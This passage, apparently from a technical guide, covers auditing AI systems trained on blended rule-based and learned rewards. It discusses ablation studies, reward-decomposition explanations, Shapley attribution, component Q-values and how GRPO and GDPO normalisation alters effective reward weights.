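| As above, but no helpfulness score on safety-related requests | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Score trained partly on human safety labels | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Same score, plus the rule reward | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |

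The model trained with the rule method scored 9.6 points higher on replies free of forbidden content than the model trained without it. The two models also differed in their example replies and in the requests they saw during reinforcement learning. A third model, with the same example replies and requests as the rule-method model but no rule reward, reached 89.2%, so the reward itself accounts for only 5.3 points, a little over half of the gain.

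The rule reward was essential for preserving the refusal style the model had already learned. After training on the example replies, but before reinforcement learning, the model refused in the ideal style 56.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the helpfulness score alone then cut this to zero.

Removing the helpfulness score from safety-related requests hardly changed the three measures. The largest difference is 2.4 points, and the standard errors are between one and two points. All three measures come from the same rule classifiers that supply the training reward, and they wouldn't detect a reply that became less useful without breaking a rule. The result therefore doesn't show that the score is useless for these requests. The standard errors come from five checkpoints near the end of training, so they leave out differences between separate training runs.

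The last two rows show that a rule's contribution depends on the learned score it is combined with. When that score came partly from human safety labels, the model was already very cautious, and adding the rule reward made it less cautious, whereas it made the other model safer. The share of replies free of forbidden content fell by 3.1 points, and the share of harmless requests the model didn't refuse rose by 16.4 points.

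### Removing terms from newer language-model rewards

Many recent papers test language-model rewards by removing components, though the tasks are rarely moral ones. In *LLM-I* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write illustrated documents, the component with the smallest weight mattered most. This was a rule, weighted 0.2, that checked whether the reply had the required number of images. A language model judged the text and the image requests with a weight of 0.5, and a model that can see images judged the finished document with a weight of 0.3.

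Training with the full reward raised a small model's benchmark score from 6.24 to 8.18 out of 10. Retraining without the text judge gave 7.85, and without the image judge 7.76. Without the rule, the score was 4.76, lower than before training, because the model avoided making images. Ranking the components by weight would have reversed their order of importance.

Two features of the design complicate this result. First, Guo and colleagues suggest that the judges overlap, so each can compensate when the other is removed. Removing one at a time would then underestimate each judge's effect. A run without either judge would have tested this. Second, the rule score multiplies the image judge's score. Setting the rule score to zero would therefore remove both terms, which carry half of the total weight, while setting it to 1 would remove only the rule's own term, which has a weight of 0.2. How to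 interpret the drop from 8.18 to 4.76 depends on which method was used.

*Atlas* (2026) trains a system to choose which model and tool to use for each question. Here too, a rule on output format mattered more than a reward based on another model's judgements. Accuracy fell from 59.4% to 53.3% when the researchers retrained without the rule, and to 56.3% when they retrained without the judgements. Answers often have to follow format rules like this to get any credit, so it's unclear how far the pattern would carry over to moral rules.

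Some ablations add components one at a time instead of removing them. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) trained models to write an outline of a maths problem before solving it. The training started with a reward for correct answers and a basic format check. Adding a penalty for outlines that gave away the solution raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems by 6.7 points, and then adding a reward for following the outline raised it by another 6.7. Gains measured this way depend on the order, because any improvement that either component could produce is credited to the one added first. On a competition set of 30 problems, a gain of 6.7 points means solving two more problems.

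Null results need the same scrutiny. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ablation without retraining. The system answered 73% of 100 questions correctly with the full reward, between 71% and 75% with any one of three components removed, and 73% with all three removed. Removing all three together was useful because the result is evidence against the components compensating for one another. But the margin of error on each figure is nearly nine points either way, so the test could easily miss a component that contributes five points.

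Retraining takes a lot of compute, so published ablations are often incomplete. *What Broke & Why* handles this well by listing, for each removal, whether the run finished and how strong a claim the result supports. For example, removing every auxiliary reward at once made the model spam its tools until the run was stopped around step 600. The guide also discloses that some of its single-component removals have not finished.

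### An ethical cost against a selfish one

Sometimes the most informative test replaces a component instead of removing it. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained simulated cars on recorded city traffic and tested them on 75 unseen scenarios. The ethical cost uses the three principles from Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, so it counts everyone on the road, while the selfish cost counts only the risk to the car itself. One version of the agent also had a "standard" mode with neither cost, though its reward still penalised collisions.

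In that version, the average risk to others was 0.398 with no cost, 0.164 with the selfish cost and 0.158 with the ethical cost. Teaching the car to avoid danger to itself achieved almost the whole reduction, which Li and Okhrin attribute to smoother and safer paths that also help everyone nearby. An auditor who had only the first and last figures would credit the full 60% reduction to concern for others. Self-protection and concern for others would each produce much of the same protection, because a collision usually harms both parties.

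Li and Okhrin's full system, which has to keep its cost below a set limit, shows more of a difference. The ethical cost gave a lower risk to others than the selfish one at all three limits they tried:

| Cost limit | Selfish cost | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.099 |

However, the spreads are about as large as the averages, and the result didn't hold for simpler versions of the system. In the version whose network had no memory of earlier moments, the ethical cost did worse at every limit. Across all four versions, it did better in five of ten comparisons. Li and Okhrin attribute the failures to ineffective training, which is plausible because only the full system kept its cost within the limit during training. This explanation also means that an ablation can't separate the behavior a component is meant to produce from whether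 the agent learned that behavior.

There is no version of the full system with either cost removed, so nobody can say how much of its low risk would remain without one of them. The two costs may also differ in scale, which would make the same numerical limit stricter for one of them.

### Removing the rules from a moral-judgement system

Few ablations directly test the combination of explicit moral rules and learned moral judgement. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report one in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Delphi is a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, mostly from people in the United States. Given a short description of an act, it predicts whether people would find it good, bad or neither.

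The hybrid version rewrites the description in several ways, breaks it into parts, and gets Delphi's judgement on each. It also applies ten written principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A solver then checks all these judgements for inconsistencies and outputs the verdict that best resolves them, instead of taking a weighted sum.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi alone on morally charged trick questions that people had put to the public demo, and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary test examples. So the principles seem to help or hurt depending on the test set. But removing the hybrid layer also removes the rewording and the splitting into parts, which could improve accuracy on their own by averaging out Delphi's mistakes. Removing only the principles and keeping those steps would show what the principles contribute.

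The change in accuracy is also a net figure. A gain of 3.7% could mean that the hybrid layer corrected 4% of the answers and made 0.3% wrong, or that it corrected 20% and made 16.3% wrong. The flip rate would distinguish the two, and a list of the flipped cases would show which moral questions were affected. On the ordinary examples, the correct answers come from the same crowdsourced collection Delphi was trained on. If a written principle overrides a prejudice that the crowd shares, this counts as an error, even though Jiang and colleagues give overriding such prejudices as one reason for adding rules.

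## Tracing a single decision to its components

Flip rates describe a whole set of cases, but a user who got a rule-breaking answer, or an investigator looking into one crash, wants to know what produced that particular choice. If the system blends its components at decision time, the log already contains most of the information needed. The auditor subtracts the rejected option's weighted components from the chosen option's and gets one number per component, positive if the component favoured the choice and negative if it counted against it. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) call this list a reward difference explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*.

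In case 9, the system chose A by a margin of 0.2. The rule contributed −0.5 to that margin, and the learned score contributed +0.7.

Two numbers are easy to read, but some rewards have ten or more components. For those, Juozapaitis and colleagues propose a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the entries needed to justify the choice:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative entries. This is the disadvantage that the chosen option had to overcome.
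2. Take the positive entries, largest first, until their sum exceeds the disadvantage. These are the critical reasons for the choice.
3. Leave out the smallest of those reasons and add up the rest. Then take the negative entries, largest first, until their combined size exceeds that sum. These are the critical reasons against, and they show why step 2 couldn't stop sooner.

In case 9, the learned score's 0.7 exceeds the disadvantage of 0.5, so the learned score alone is sufficient. The rule is the only reason against. In an example with more components, the chosen reply gains 0.5 on a safety rule, 0.4 on honesty and 0.1 on politeness, and loses 0.55 on helpfulness and 0.1 on brevity. The disadvantage is 0.65, so the safety rule and honesty are both needed to exceed it. Without honesty, the safety rule's 0.5 would not outweigh the 0.55 lost on helpfulness, so helpfulness is the one critical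 reason against. The explanation leaves out politeness and brevity.

The method adds little when every entry is positive, as in case 6, where the rule contributes +0.5 and the learned score +0.2. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe both sets as empty in this situation, which signals that the chosen option is better on every component. (Read strictly, their formula would list the largest reason, because an empty set sums to 0 and the total must exceed 0.) Either way, the explanation doesn't show that each component would have been enough alone.

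The result also depends on how the designer divided the reward. If the learned score in case 9 came from two models that contributed 0.35 each, both would be critical, even though the decision would be the same.

### Dividing credit for the choice

Shapley values can divide the credit for a single choice among a score's components, just as they can divide the score's variance. Each group of components is assigned +1 if it alone would produce the system's choice, −1 if it would produce the other option, and 0 if it would produce a tie. As before, a component's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the components can be added.

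Two components can be added in two orders. In case 9, adding the rule first moves the payoff from 0 to −1, because the rule alone would pick B. Adding the learned score then moves it to +1. If the learned score is added first, the payoff moves from 0 to +1, and adding the rule changes nothing. The rule's value is the average of its two changes to the payoff, −1 and 0, which is −0.5. The learned score's value is the average of 2 and 1, which is 1.5. In case 6, whichever component is added first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 0.5.

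| Cases | Rule | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 9 and 10 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of all ten | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The values in each case add up to 1. In an overdetermined case, the components split the credit equally, although removing either one alone wouldn't flip the decision. The values are more useful when safety components overlap. In the earlier version of case 8, where a classifier for dangerous content duplicates the rule, the two safety components get 0.67 each and the learned score gets −0.33. If the two penalties were only 0.2 each, against the learned score's 0.3, the system would need both penalties to reach B, and the values would be 1, 1 and −1.

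These values don't depend on the size of the margin. In case 9 the learned score gets 1.5 for a lead of 1.4, and it would also get 1.5 for a lead of 14. With two components, every case that isn't a tie falls into one of the four patterns in the table, so the values add nothing to what the ten-case table already showed. On conflict cases, the rule's average value is twice its win rate, minus 0.5.

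Shapley values also depend on a convention about ties. The calculation assumes that a system with no components would be undecided. If the code instead picks A in a tie, the payoff in case 6 starts at +1, neither component adds anything, and both get zero. An auditor who uses Shapley values should state the starting payoff.

Applying the same method to the score difference instead of the choice gives the reward difference explanation, because each component contributes the same amount to a plain sum whatever order the components are added in. It makes sense to report both results, since the reward difference explanation shows the size of each component's contribution, and the attribution for the choice shows how credit divides when components overlap.

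### Choices with later consequences

A choice often matters for the decisions it leads to, but the analysis so far counts only its immediate score. Suppose a chatbot gets a borderline request and can either refuse, which scores 0 on both components, or ask a clarifying question, which scores 0.2 on the learned component and breaks no rule. If it asks, its next decision will be identical to case 9, where it picks the rule-breaking answer with a lead of 1.4 over a harmless reply that scores 0. The logged rule difference for the first decision is 0, even though that decision leads directly to a violation.

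Reinforcement learning handles delayed consequences with a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward the system can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step. When the reward is a weighted sum, the Q-function splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = w_R·Q_R(s, a) + w_M·Q_M(s, a)

Q_R is the expected future total of the rule component alone, and Q_M is that of the learned component alone. The split holds because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. The split also requires Q_R and Q_M to describe the same policy.

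With γ at 0.9, asking the question has a Q_R of −0.9 and a Q_M of 0.2 + 0.9·1.4 = 1.46. At equal weights, the reward difference explanation for asking instead of refusing is −0.45 for the rule and +0.73 for the learned score, so the explanation now accounts for the violation that asking led to.

### Training one output per component

An agent normally learns only the total. To learn the parts as well, the developer changes the training as follows:

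1. Make the environment return one reward per component instead of the sum.
2. Give the Q-network, the neural network that estimates future reward, one output per component.
3. For each recorded step, find the next action with the highest weighted total. Move each output towards its own reward plus γ times its own estimate for that next action.
4. Choose actions by the weighted total of the outputs.

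Mistakes tend to happen at step 3. An older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), calculates each output as if the agent will next do whatever is best for that component. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with gold, a monster, cliffs and treasure. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until the episode ended. The treasure estimate was based on collecting the treasure next, and the gold estimate on going for the gold first. The agent couldn't do both, but the sum of the two estimates was higher than the estimate for taking the treasure at once. When each output was based on the best action for the total, as in step 3, the estimates almost exactly matched the true values. They also proved that this version converges to the correct components when the program stores a separate value for every situation and action, but the proof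 doesn't cover neural networks.

Another method, SARSA, updates each output using the action the agent takes next during training, including random exploratory actions. Its estimates were also accurate in the grid world. But *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a strategy game, a SARSA agent's estimates contained heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when the agent was attacking enemies. The agent had sometimes hit friendly units at random during training, and its estimates still included that risk, although the finished agent appeared to attack them only when it had no other option. An auditor of a moral blend could see a large rule penalty in such an explanation and wrongly expect the system to break the rule.

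Juozapaitis and colleagues also decomposed the decisions of an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, and small "shaping" rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the pad help the agent learn. Near the ground, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most, the shaping rewards almost entirely determined the agent's decisions. The largest penalty hardly appeared in the explanations, and a blend's written weights can mislead in a similar way.

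However, Q-values assume that the agent returns to its usual policy after the action being evaluated. A competent pilot can correct one bad engine firing, so the difference in expected crash penalty between the two actions is close to zero, even if that penalty is the reason the agent learned to fly competently. Similarly, a model that has thoroughly learned a rule could show a rule difference near zero in most of its decisions.

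### How hard each component pushes

A car's steering angle or a robot's joint force can take any value in a range, so there is no short list of options to compare. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended component Q-functions to such actions and introduced a measure called influence.

They start from an ideal definition, which is the distance between the action of the best policy and the action of the best policy trained without the component. Measuring that would take another training run for each component, so they replace the best policy with a single small improvement to the current one. In that step, the action moves a little way up the slope of Q. The slope is the gradient ∇Q, which points in the direction that raises Q fastest and is longer when Q is steeper. With λ as the step size, the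 influence of component i is

I_i = λ·‖∇Q − ∇Q_without i‖

In a linear blend, Q and Q_without i differ only by w_i·Q_i, so the formula reduces to

I_i = λ·‖w_i·∇Q_i‖

The other components have dropped out of the formula and matter only indirectly, by helping determine the action at which the slope is measured. Influence is therefore the step size times the length of the component's own weighted slope. It measures how hard the component pushes on the action, not whether the push changed the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues describe low influence as meaning that removing the component would not alter the decision. But the formula guarantees neither that removing a low-influence component leaves the decision unchanged nor that removing a high-influence one changes it.

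For example, let a be the fraction of the requested detail that a reply includes, from 0 to 1. If the weighted learned score is 3a and the weighted rule penalty is −a, the system gives full detail. The rule accounts for a quarter of the two terms' combined absolute size, but removing it would leave the reply unchanged.

If the learned score is a and the penalty is −a², the best reply has a = 0.5, where the learned score pushes a up with a slope of 1 and the rule pushes it down with a slope of 1. If the learned score is only 0.2a, the best reply has a = 0.1, and the two slopes are 0.2 and −0.2. The rule has far more effect on the second reply, but each component's fractional influence, its share of the total push, is 50% in both examples.

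A two-component blend always gives a 50/50 reading when the action is at the peak of the total score and not at the end of the action's range, because the two components' pushes must cancel there. With more components, none can account for more than half of the total push. A real agent is only near the peak, so its readings will vary, but a 50/50 reading is no evidence that a rule and a learned score have equal priority.

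### The walker that stood still

Influence is more useful for comparing several components during training, which is how MacGlashan and colleagues mainly use it. In one of their test environments, Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a simulated two-legged robot must cross obstacles. Its reward is the sum of four components: forward progress, a penalty for falling, a penalty for using the motors, and a term that discourages head movement.

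Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than forward progress. The agent was standing still, and its estimates of future forward progress were close to zero. An agent at that stage falls far more often than it walks, and standing still avoids the penalty. As the agent improved, forward progress became the stronger influence. In a recording of a trained agent, it outweighed the penalty except at two moments, when the robot was about to fall into a pit and after it got stuck.

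The remedy was to start the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raise it to 1 during training. Forward progress then had the greater influence from early on, and across ten trials the change significantly increased forward progress over the first 200,000 training steps. (The printed formula would bring the weight almost to 1 within 10,000 steps, but the paper gives one million, so the formula probably counts steps in a different unit.)

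Knox and colleagues recommended the same approach for collision penalties but did not test it. The walker experiment is evidence that the schedule speeds up learning, but not that it produces a better final policy, because the decomposed agent eventually learned to walk well without it.

In the spacecraft task, the same measure gave a result close to that of Juozapaitis and colleagues. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, and the landing reward had little effect at the start. The shaping rewards therefore mattered most from moment to moment in both studies, which used different algorithms and different measures.

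### What decomposition costs in training

Predicting several totals is harder than predicting one. MacGlashan and colleagues compared their decomposed agent with soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm it extends, on eight simulated control tasks with ten runs each. The simplest version of their agent did significantly worse than soft actor-critic and needed two changes to match it.

The first change is to a common safeguard in which two networks estimate Q and the algorithm uses the lower estimate. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component makes the total too pessimistic, so the modified algorithm takes all the components from whichever network has the lower total. The second change is a method called CAGrad, which stops one component's errors from overwhelming the training of the others. Without it, the agent did badly on a task with a four-legged robot because episodes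 rarely ended early, and the rare endings caused huge prediction errors.

With both changes, the decomposed agent slightly outperformed the standard one overall, though its scores varied more. It also trained far more slowly. On the walker task, the standard algorithm ran 174 training steps per second, compared with 142 for the decomposed one and 26 for the decomposed one with CAGrad. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that a faster solver could recover some of that speed.

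### When the estimates mislead

Component Q-values are a neural network's predictions and can be wrong. An auditor can check them by running the policy and comparing each prediction with the total discounted reward that the component earned. When MacGlashan and colleagues did this for the spacecraft, the predicted landing reward stopped changing in the last moments of the flight. This happened because the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and nothing in the agent's input changed during the wait. After they gave the agent a count of the time since the craft stopped moving, the correlation between prediction and outcome in those last steps rose from 0.52 to 0.996.

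Checking the sign of each component's estimate takes less work. A penalty can never have a positive total, so if a rule component is always −1 or 0 and γ is 0.9, any estimate above 0 or below −10 is an error. Both research groups found positive estimates for penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced theirs to the optimiser, which produced small errors early in training that the updates then amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues forced the crash estimate to stay at or below zero, which made it easier to interpret but did not change how well the agent learned.

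Even accurate estimates of the component Q-functions describe only the current policy, so they may not show what the system would do under different weights. The totals can still be recomputed, because the weights are not part of the component Q-functions. In the chatbot example, raising the rule's weight to 0.7 changes the question's total to 0.7·(−0.9) + 0.3·1.46, or about −0.19. That is worse than the 0 for refusing, so by this calculation the chatbot would refuse immediately.

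But a chatbot retrained with the new weights would not give the rule-breaking answer in the second turn, because the penalty of 0.7 exceeds the weighted lead of 0.42. It would give the harmless reply instead, which makes asking the question worth 0.06, so it would ask first. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. A weight sweep on stored Q-values therefore can't replace retraining.

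The method also works best for agents that choose actions using a learned Q-function. If an algorithm improves its policy directly from the rewards it collected, the component estimates are less closely tied to the agent's decisions. Language models with several rewards are often trained this way, and then need other attribution methods.

### Do such explanations help people?

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues trained agents with different priorities and asked online participants to identify those priorities. One study used a highway driving game, with 127 participants after screening, and the other used Pacman, with 159. Participants saw pairs of goals, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

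Some participants saw bar charts of the component Q-values in selected situations, and others saw short videos of the agent playing. The situations were chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects moments where the choice of action matters a lot. The bar charts significantly improved accuracy in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and adding it to the bar charts made no significant difference overall.

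Participants still had trouble ranking priorities with similar weights, and an audit usually concerns such small differences. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Of the participants who saw both kinds of explanation, 55% put these in the right order, compared with 44% of those who saw the charts for random situations, 26% of those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18% of those who saw random videos. For a Pacman agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, no more than 31% of any group answered correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

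Participants' confidence and satisfaction did not match their accuracy. People who saw the charts were right more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they did not feel surer of their answers. So asking users whether an explanation was helpful is a poor way to evaluate it.

Two features of the design weaken the result. Septon and colleagues trained the agents with HRA, so the bars add up to the score the agent used but may not accurately predict the reward it would receive. In Pacman, they also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bar charts displayed, so participants with charts could see part of the basis for the correct answers. The driving result is more convincing because the reward numbers set the intended order there.

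Septon and colleagues needed to look at the Q-values because the rewards were a poor guide to an agent's priorities. Their first Pacman agent earned 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, all weighted equally. Yet its priorities were in the reverse order of the points, with ordinary pills first because the maze contains so many.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had earlier run a laboratory study with 124 students who had never taken an AI course. Those who saw reward bars described the agent's reasoning better than those who didn't. But only the group that saw both the bars and saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that most affect an estimate, did significantly better than the group with no explanation.

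The explanations did not reliably help participants predict the agent's next action. In three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best, and several participants complained about the amount of information. However, everyone who noticed the exaggerated penalties for friendly damage had seen the bars. Only eight people did, though finding such an error is closer to an auditor's job than predicting a move.

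*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes a cleaner test. Researchers train several agents in one environment, each on a different reward function, and ask users to identify each agent's goal from its explanations. The correct answer is the reward function used in training, so it is known independently of the explanations.

### Adding time and words

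A component Q-value combines how likely an outcome is with how soon it would happen. With γ at 0.9, a rule total of −0.35 could mean a 35% chance of a violation now or a certain violation ten steps later. The two cases call for different responses, since someone could still prevent the later violation.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, separate the two by predicting the probability of each event at each future step. They train estimates of the total over one step, two steps, three steps and so on, then subtract each total from the next.

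One example is a simulated taxi that loses 100 points if it runs out of fuel. In one situation, driving south gave about a 50% probability of running out at the sixth step. That choice makes sense compared with driving east, which carried a similar risk one step earlier and took a longer route with a stop for fuel. A single Q-value for the fuel penalty would have been similar for both directions and would not have shown the timing.

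The taxi world is small enough to calculate exact values, and the predictions were tested against them. The average errors were tiny. The largest errors in a predicted probability were between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose, but reached 0.78 for actions it rejected. A reward difference explanation needs predictions for both the chosen and the rejected action, so an auditor should be most careful with the rejected action's numbers.

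Auditors can't always train extra outputs, for instance when they receive a finished policy. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead runs a simulator forward from the situation in question and adds up each component's reward along the way. This requires the reward functions and a good simulator. It also shows only the consequences of an action, and a policy that doesn't calculate Q-values may have chosen the action for other reasons.

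TalkToAgent uses several language models and these calculations to answer questions asked in ordinary language. One model picks the analysis, another writes code that splits the reward function into components, and another describes the resulting charts in words. On 90 sample questions about a system of water tanks, the best version picked the right type of analysis 97.5% of the time.

That figure covers only the choice of analysis. Kim and colleagues assessed the written explanations by reading examples themselves and did not test them on users. A language model that misreads a chart could write an explanation as fluent as a correct one, so the auditor should keep the component numbers next to the text.

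## Auditing a model trained on a blended reward

A language model trained on a blended reward does not contain the blend weights, and it usually has no separate Q-values for each reward component either. The blend weights affected the model through the training signal, and the size of their effect depended on how easily the model could earn each reward, how the algorithm rescaled the rewards, and when each reward stopped improving. An auditor therefore has to study the training run as well as the model.

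### How GRPO turns rewards into a training signal

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against other responses to the same prompt:

1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt, typically between 4 and 16.
2. Multiply each response's rewards by their weights and add them up.
3. Subtract the group's mean total and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
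4. Adjust the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, with larger adjustments for larger advantages.

The division in step 3 discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, shows this with two responses and two equally weighted rewards that are each 0 or 1, so a response can total 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If they are 0 and 2, the difference doubles, but so does the standard deviation, and the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same result. Training therefore favors the better response equally strongly whether it satisfied one more reward than the other or two more.

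Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a reward's weight. Suppose all 16 answers to a hard maths problem are wrong, and eight of them are too long. Only the length reward differs within the group, so each short answer gets an advantage of 0.97 and each long one −0.97. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.25 shrinks the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. The same would happen in cases 1 to 5 of the ten-case example, where GRPO would push the model towards the higher learned score equally strongly, whatever positive weight the designer gave that score.

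Skipping the division seems an obvious remedy, and Liu and colleagues tried it. They trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward of 0 or 1 for using the required format and another between −3 and 3 for making the correct call. The results are averages over five runs:

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
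| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

All three kinds of training used equal stated weights, but the model never learned the format without the division. This is probably because the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward. The division raises the format reward to full strength in groups where only the format differs, and without it the format signal stays small.

### Normalising each reward separately

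GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward within the group before applying the weights and adding the results. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts. In the two-response example, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as those for totals of 0 and 1. (Liu and colleagues also write that GDPO can separate three responses that all total 1. At equal weights it can't, because each response then earns exactly one of the two rewards, so the two normalised scores cancel.)

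Separate normalisation also changes what the weights mean, so the exchange rate of 1 no longer holds. Suppose GDPO trained a model on the ten cases, with options A and B as the two responses in each group. With only two responses, every gap becomes the same size after normalisation, so the learned lead of 0.6 in case 8 counts as much as the lead of 1.6 in case 10. At equal weights, the rule and the learned score cancel in all three conflicts, and the model learns nothing from them. If the rule's weight is even slightly above 0.5, the training signal favours the rule in all three conflicts, and if it is slightly below, the signal favours the learned score in all of them.

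In larger groups, the penalty depends on how many other responses broke the rule. If one response in 16 breaks it, that response's normalised rule score is −3.75. If 15 of the 16 break it, each of them gets −0.25. At equal weights, a lone rule-breaker can never have a positive advantage, because normalised learned scores cannot exceed 3.75. Under GRPO it could, if its learned score were far enough above the others. So two developers could use the same rewards and weights but train models with different priorities.

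### A weight sweep that barely moved the model

Liu and colleagues also trained models on competition maths with two rewards of 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. With GDPO, correctness then recovered and kept improving. Under GRPO, correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest response in each batch grew sharply. The average length reward stayed almost perfect, so a log of averages alone would not have shown that growth.

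They then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model with four different weights on length. The table shows how often its answers to problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, went over the limit. The untrained model went over 85.6% of the time.

| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned reward | GDPO, conditioned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
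| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

In the first two columns, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed anything. Liu and colleagues see a clear effect only at 0.25, and even that is tiny compared with the effect of having a length reward at all. Under GRPO, training at full weight cut the violation rate by 83.5 points, and training at a quarter of that weight cut it by 2.8 points less.

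They attribute this to difficulty, since a model can earn the length reward by stopping sooner, which is much easier than solving more problems. The weight on an easy reward mostly affects how fast the model learns to earn it, and the model will learn to earn it anyway unless another reward opposes it strongly enough. The cancelled weights described above would add to the insensitivity under GRPO, but they can't fully explain it, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising and was about as insensitive.

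The sweep is limited as evidence because it seems to use one training run per weight, whereas the tool-calling results average five. GDPO's violation rate also rose to 1.5% and then fell back to 0.8% as the weight went down, which the monotonicity check would flag as noise or incomplete training. Under GRPO, accuracy changed slightly more than length, rising by about one point at each step from 50.2% to 53.3%, though one point on AIME is only about five answers out of 480. No run used the correctness reward alone, so the experiment can't show how much the length reward reduced accuracy.

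### Paying the easy reward only when the hard one is met

The last two columns of the table show the fix that Liu and colleagues recommend, which is to give the length reward only to answers that are both short enough and correct. With a length weight of w, a wrong answer now totals 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer totals 1, and a correct short answer totals 1 + w. Before the change, a wrong short answer totalled w, so at equal weights it tied with a correct long one. Groups in which every answer is wrong no longer push the model towards brevity.

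With the conditioned reward, each change in the weight shifted the model's behavior in the expected direction, but by uneven amounts. Under GDPO, the violation rate rose from 12.3% to 31.9% as the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, then barely changed. At equal weights, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the model also went over the limit more often.

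These rewards measure correctness, format and length, not moral qualities. Normalisation works the same way for any rewards, so the cancelled weights and shifting penalties would also appear in a moral blend. Auditors still need to measure which reward is easy, and by how much, for each system. A moral blend could well have an easy reward too, because a chatbot can satisfy most safety rules by refusing.

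That possibility makes it risky to copy conditioning without thought, because conditioning one reward on another gives priority to the second. If the rule is the easy reward and a designer conditions it on a high learned score, the learned score takes priority. A designer who wants the rule to take priority should give the learned score only to replies that follow the rule, and the learned score must never be negative. Suppose both weights are 0.5, a compliant reply has a learned score of −1.2, and a rule-breaking reply gets a penalty of −1 but no learned score. The compliant reply totals −0.6 and the violation −0.5, so training favours the violation. Shifting the learned score so that its lowest value is 0 solves this.

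### Rewards that stop improving

A reward saturates when nearly every response earns it, or when the model stops getting better at it. Which reward saturates first varies between tasks. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, trained models to identify things such as car models and plant species from images. They report that a format reward can saturate early and dominate the total, and they independently proposed normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, found the opposite order in the tool-calling task. Under GRPO, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and only then did the format reward begin to rise from near zero. So a designer can't assume that the reward a program can check will be the easier one to learn.

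He and colleagues argue that normalising each reward separately works badly when a reward is saturated. Once nearly all responses score about the same, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and normalisation enlarges them. In their four-response example, fluctuations of 0.05 in a saturated reward become normalised scores of ±1.41, close to the 1.73 produced by a real difference in the other reward. The noise then reverses the order of two responses.

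Their method, SAW, multiplies each reward's weight by a factor that it recalculates at every step. The factor is proportional to the reward's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a different factor, based on how far the average reward is from its maximum:

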